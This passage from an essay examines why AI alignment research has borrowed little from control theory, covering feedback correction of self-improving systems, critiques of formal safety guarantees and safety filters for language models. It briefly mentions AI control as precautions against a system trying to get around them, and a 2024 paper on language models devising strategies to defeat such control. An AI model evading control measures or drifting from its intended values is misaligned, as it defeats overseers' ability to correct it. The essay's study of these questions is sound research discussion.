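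He proposed using feedback instead. After each round of self-improvement, developers would test the system and measure how far it had moved from its intended values. They would then correct it by further training or by changing its internal representations. Evaluations and studies of the network's internals would serve as the sensors. Delays make any system harder to control, so developers would pause the AI between rounds. He pointed out that feedback can work with a crude model, as a thermostat works without equations for the air in a room.

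A simple calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose a single number measures how far the system's values are from their target, starting at 1. Each round of self-improvement multiplies the deviation, and the developers then remove 30% of whatever they measure:

| Growth per round | Correction | Deviation after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 117 |
| 10% | 30% of the true deviation | practically zero |
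| 40% | 30% of the true deviation | 0.36 |
| 50% | 30% of the true deviation | 11.5 |
| 10% | 30% of a measurement that is always 1 too low | 1.3 |

The developers need to know only that growth stays below about 43% a round, because the deviation shrinks at any growth rate below that limit. The deviation is a Lyapunov function only if the limit holds. If the developers don't know that it holds, feedback may still work, but nobody can prove in advance that it will.

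One commenter made essentially this objection, writing that nobody knows the relevant "physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot a realistic course towards good values and keep a system on it. He thought learning that physics was the hard part and saw little in control theory that would help. Another warned that an AI system's abilities may cross thresholds, making past trends misleading. In the table, this would be growth suddenly rising from 10% to 50%.

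A third commenter, who clearly knew control engineering, focused on measurement. Engineers need clever controllers because their motors and valves have only limited influence on a system, but developers can change any number in a neural network. If developers could reliably measure how far the network was from the target, they could train it straight towards the target without control theory. Because they can't, a controller would reproduce its sensors' errors, as in the last row of the table.

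The objection is strong, although it underrates the value of repeated correction when each round of self-improvement causes new errors. The essay also argues for feedback in general, and much of its case rests on simple controllers that work in practice without certificates. It therefore gives a reason to study control theory but doesn't supply the conditions that a Lyapunov or reachability proof would need.

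Models of users are more promising. Bajcsy and Fisac note that AI systems trained on human behaviour can already predict traffic, simulate conversations and play the negotiation game Diplomacy much as people do. But a safety filter that relies on a simulator of typical behaviour may not guard against the rare response that causes harm, and Bajcsy and Fisac leave open how much pessimism is appropriate.

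### What critics of formal guarantees get right

The most detailed criticism concerns formal guarantees for AI in general, including the 2024 proposal. Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that certain bugs could not make its software fail. But they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

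He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%. Similarly, companies have invested heavily in the safety of self-driving cars, and engineers formally verify parts of them, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Someone would have to inspect the hardware for defects and hidden changes. A user of a chatbot on a remote server has no way to check which system is answering.

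Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to the program that runs. He thinks a world model and a safety specification don't remove the difficulty, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying specific threats, though he still wants formal verification as one method among several.

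Ammann replies that not every guarantee needs a complete simulation, because a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without specifying what the temperature will be. She also relies on a trusted backup controller and on checks for measurements that contradict the model, much as the Berkeley group did with its quadrotors.

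Lyapunov and reachability methods don't provide a way to find trustworthy ranges. A range for wind can be based on measurements and physics, but no comparable science exists for what people do with a chatbot's answers. Ammann concedes this. She thinks the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

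Some of the criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal. One reader objected that Dickson treats it as if it made the same claims as an earlier, bolder paper by two of the same researchers. The proposal allows for probabilities and uncertainty, and it doesn't promise that nothing will go wrong. But the main criticism still holds: a guarantee is only as good as the evidence for its assumptions, and for language models that evidence is often weak.

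### Billions of parameters

Grid methods for reachability can handle only about six state variables, and the largest example in Yarbrough and colleagues' 2026 results had ten. While these limits held, language models became the focus of much AI research, and no available method came close to certifying one.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, reports that one of the main objections to using control theory in alignment is that AI systems have too many dimensions, respond too irregularly and behave in ways that nobody can model. He answers that control theory includes methods for uncertain systems, and that engineers often use approximate solutions and short planning horizons when exact solutions would take too much computation.

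That answer is only partly satisfactory, because approximation makes a method usable but usually removes its guarantee, as happened when neural networks replaced grids in reachability analysis. A better answer is that the number of parameters matters only for some tasks. A verifier has to analyze the network itself to prove something about its outputs, but a safety filter needs only a model of what the network's actions do. Baheri and Wei's file system, for example, was described by a handful of yes-or-no facts, regardless of the size of the language model that used it.

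Scale was therefore a good reason not to try to certify language models themselves, but a weaker reason not to supervise their actions. Such supervision mattered less, though, before language models began to use tools.

### Two meanings of control

Perrier argues that alignment research neglects control theory. He finds that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, without the formal framework that would let researchers generalise or compare results. He says formal control is often implicit or absent, particularly where people need assurances about unfamiliar situations. He makes an exception for game theory, which researchers have applied to many AI problems.

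His paper argues a position and doesn't count publications, so it shows that one researcher sees a gap but gives little evidence of how large the gap is. Other signs support him. The 2019 theory of traps includes something like a safe set and a fallback policy, but derives them from learning theory. The 2025 essay ends by recommending introductory lectures on control, which suggests that its author did not expect most readers to know the basics.

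The two fields even use the word "control" differently. Engineers use it to mean measuring a system and acting on it to keep it where it should be. In alignment research, "AI control" has come to mean precautions designed to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to get around them. Someone who searches for work on controlling AI may therefore find a large literature that doesn't use Lyapunov functions.

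But the communities were never completely separate. Alessandro Abate, who helped develop the certificate program Fossil, also co-wrote a 2024 paper, which Perrier cites, on whether language models can devise strategies to defeat AI control. The third commenter on the 2025 essay listed several standard techniques for designing controllers before explaining why they would not help, so at least some alignment researchers understood control theory well when they rejected it.

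### Which explanation fits the uptake since 2024?

A good reason not to borrow a method is that the new problem doesn't meet a condition the method needs. Alignment gives two such reasons, since "what people want" has no failure set and there is no limit on how self-improvement changes a system. The size of the network and the possibility of hostile intent are weaker reasons to reject safety filters, because the filter theorem makes no assumption about either. No source shows that researchers rejected filters on those grounds, but any who did may not have known the theorem well.

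The explanations also make different predictions about who would take up the methods, when and for what:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | filters come first where failure is easy to define | true of shopping budgets and deleted files, less so of offensive text |
| Threat | interest depends on whether a method covers hostile systems | Baheri and Wei's certificate does, but most of the work doesn't focus on them |
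| Models | filters come first where a simulator or good records exist | true of ReGuard's driving test and the file system |
| Scale | filters for language follow neural versions of reachability | true, but about six years later |
| Community | people who know control theory make the first moves | true of Bajcsy, Fisac and Bansal |

The community explanation best explains who acted, but not when. Fisac had known both fields for years before he and Bajcsy proposed filters for chatbots. By then the technology had changed. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million weekly users within about a year, more than the number of people who fly each week. They also saw that the same kind of AI could supply two things control theory lacked, a general representation of a conversation and a way to predict how people respond. The lack of models and the problem of scale therefore explain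 the timing better, and the problem of specification helps explain why the first tests involved such limited tasks.

The threat explanation predicts the least. Google DeepMind was still concentrating on misuse and misalignment in 2025, when the first filters for language models appeared. But much of the new work came from people trained in control, who may never have shared the alignment researchers' view of the threat, so their papers can't show whether that view had kept others away. A better test would be whether alignment researchers without a background in control adopt the methods. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI comes closest to such a case, but the well-known AI researchers behind it wrote it with specialists in verification and control.
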